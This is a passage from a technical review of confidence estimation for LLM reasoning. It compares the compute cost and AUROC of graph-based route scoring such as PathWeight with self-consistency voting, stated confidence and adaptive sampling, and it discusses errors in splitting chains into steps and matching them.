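| 5 | 81.7 | 14.0 | 110 | 9 |
| 10 | 84.0 | 10.4 | 495 | 28 |
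| 20 | 84.5 | 10.1 | 2,090 | 97 |

The estimate assumes 40 tokens per step and 130 tokens of instructions per judge call. It uses the May 2026 prices in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, which are $12 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $0.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5 mini, the judge. It excludes the cost of the prompts for the chains and of the judge's very short replies.

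On these assumptions, PathWeight makes good use of compute when it samples few chains. With five chains, it uses about as much compute as self-consistency with nine samples, and its AUROC of 81.7% is higher than the 79.3% that self-consistency reached with ten. With ten chains, the fair comparison is self-consistency with 28 samples, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. Doubling the number of chains from ten to 20 raises AUROC by half a point but more than triples the compute.

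The result depends heavily on the judge being cheap to run. In the Llama experiments, the judge was about the same size as the model that wrote the chains. If reading a token costs a sixth as much as writing one, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro, PathWeight would cost the same as 13 votes when it uses three chains and the same as 156 votes when it uses ten.

Extra votes have diminishing returns too. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) splits the expected squared error of a vote share into two parts. If the model gives an answer with probability $p$, $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and there are $n$ samples, the error is

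$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(p-z)^2$$

More samples shrink only the first part, which comes from estimating $p$. For a correct answer with $p=0.6$, the total is 0.24 with three samples, 0.184 with ten and 0.172 with twenty, and it can't fall below 0.16. For a wrong answer with the same $p$, the limit is 0.36. Votes alone can't remove the second part, which sets these limits, so a method that adds a different kind of information has more room to improve.

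The model's stated confidence needs no extra calls if the model writes the number after its answer. Del and colleagues measured AUROC for the vote share, stated confidence and the average of the two, with three open reasoning models.

| Subject and score | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, vote share | – | 70.6 | 76.1 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics, stated confidence | 71.3 | 73.4 | 79.7 | 81.4 |
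| Mathematics, both | – | 84.2 | 86.8 | 88.4 |
| Science and engineering, vote share | – | 66.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Science and engineering, stated confidence | 73.8 | 75.8 | 77.9 | 78.3 |
| Science and engineering, both | – | 80.2 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Humanities, vote share | – | 63.3 | 69.3 | 71.3 |
| Humanities, stated confidence | 68.5 | 70.4 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| Humanities, both | – | 74.9 | 76.4 | 77.0 |

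In all three subject areas, the combination with two samples outperformed either score alone with eight. Graph methods should have to beat this baseline, because it uses six fewer samples and requires no matching. The models and questions differ from those in the PathWeight tests, so the table doesn't show whether the combination or PathWeight is better.

Del and colleagues also compared long and short reasoning with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, at the same total number of tokens. Vote shares ranked answers much better when the model used those tokens for many short solutions instead of a few long ones. Stated confidence still ranked answers well with long reasoning. Route scoring also depends on repeated sampling, so it may suffer similarly when chains are long.

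None of the main route-scoring tests gives every method the same amount of computation. Even in Wang and Zhang's benchmark, PathWeight and semantic entropy each used five samples, but PathWeight also needed an extractor and step matching.

The closest published cost comparison is in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*. Its method combines four chains with embeddings, stated confidence and a few calls to other models, but doesn't use a graph of steps. It cost 51.4% less than self-consistency with ten chains, and generating the four chains accounted for 70% to 88% of its cost. The extra calls cost little because the method doesn't compare every step with every other chain.

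### Stopping early

The route scores always give a unanimous answer a confidence of 1, so a program can skip the matching when all the chains agree. Zhang and colleagues suggested this shortcut but did not test it. About a quarter of the votes in the *Reasoning Consensus* experiments were unanimous, so it would have skipped roughly that share of the matching. It would skip more on easy questions. GUT and Topo-UQ can't use it, because their scores still vary when the answers agree.

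A user can also stop sampling early, as adaptive versions of self-consistency do once the answers agree strongly enough. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticizes these rules for treating every response as equally informative. The paper's method, ReASC, accepts the first response if its confidence exceeds a calibrated threshold. Otherwise it keeps sampling and gives confident responses more weight.

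Weighted votes can reduce the number of samples even without a stopping rule. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) describes a method that weights each vote by p(true) and matches the accuracy of self-consistency with over 40% fewer samples on average. That saving applies to choosing answers, so it may not carry over to AUROC. Computing p(true) also adds a model call for each response.

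*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) points out that deciding separately for each question when to stop sampling makes the total number of samples unpredictable. It proposes dividing a fixed number of samples across a batch of questions instead. In its example with 16 samples and four questions, giving each question four samples leaves two wrong, while moving samples from the easy questions to the hard ones gets all four right.

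### Running time and price

Generating chains in parallel saves time. When Liang and colleagues timed their method, GUT, with Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, sampling ten chains took about 2.5 times as long as a single pass. GUT's total time was similar to that of semantic entropy and of Topo-UQ with five graphs. They recommend nine chains as a compromise between computation and performance.

These timings come from a group that generated short chains with a small model on its own graphics processors. A user who pays a provider by the token saves time by sampling in parallel but still pays for all ten chains. Zhang and colleagues report no running times for the route scores, which need hundreds of judge calls that could also run in parallel.

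### Errors in splitting and matching

Each comparison can also introduce an error. If ten short chains have no steps in common and the NLI model wrongly accepts 1% of the 1,361 pairs, the graph will contain about 14 false matches. With 300 steps per chain, the same error rate produces about 40,000. Merging makes the problem worse, because one false match can join two groups of steps that are otherwise correct.

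The low rate of loops in Zhang and colleagues' graphs, under 5%, is little evidence of how often the judge was wrong, because a false match creates a loop only if it conflicts with the order of other steps. A false match between two unrelated steps at similar positions usually creates no loop, but it can still open a path from one argument to the other's answer.

Zhang and colleagues suggest stricter matching or averaging the scores over several possible graphs. Stricter matching misses more true matches, which makes PathWeight behave more like a plain vote. Averaging over five graphs from separate rounds of judging would raise the number of calls from 495 to 2,475.

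Splitting the text into steps can also go wrong. Asking for numbered steps avoids an extra model but changes how the reasoning model writes. Wang and Zhang used an extractor because the steps in ordinary text were often too long to process directly. The extractor adds a processing stage for each response, and any step it omits, rewords or divides differently changes the graph before matching begins.
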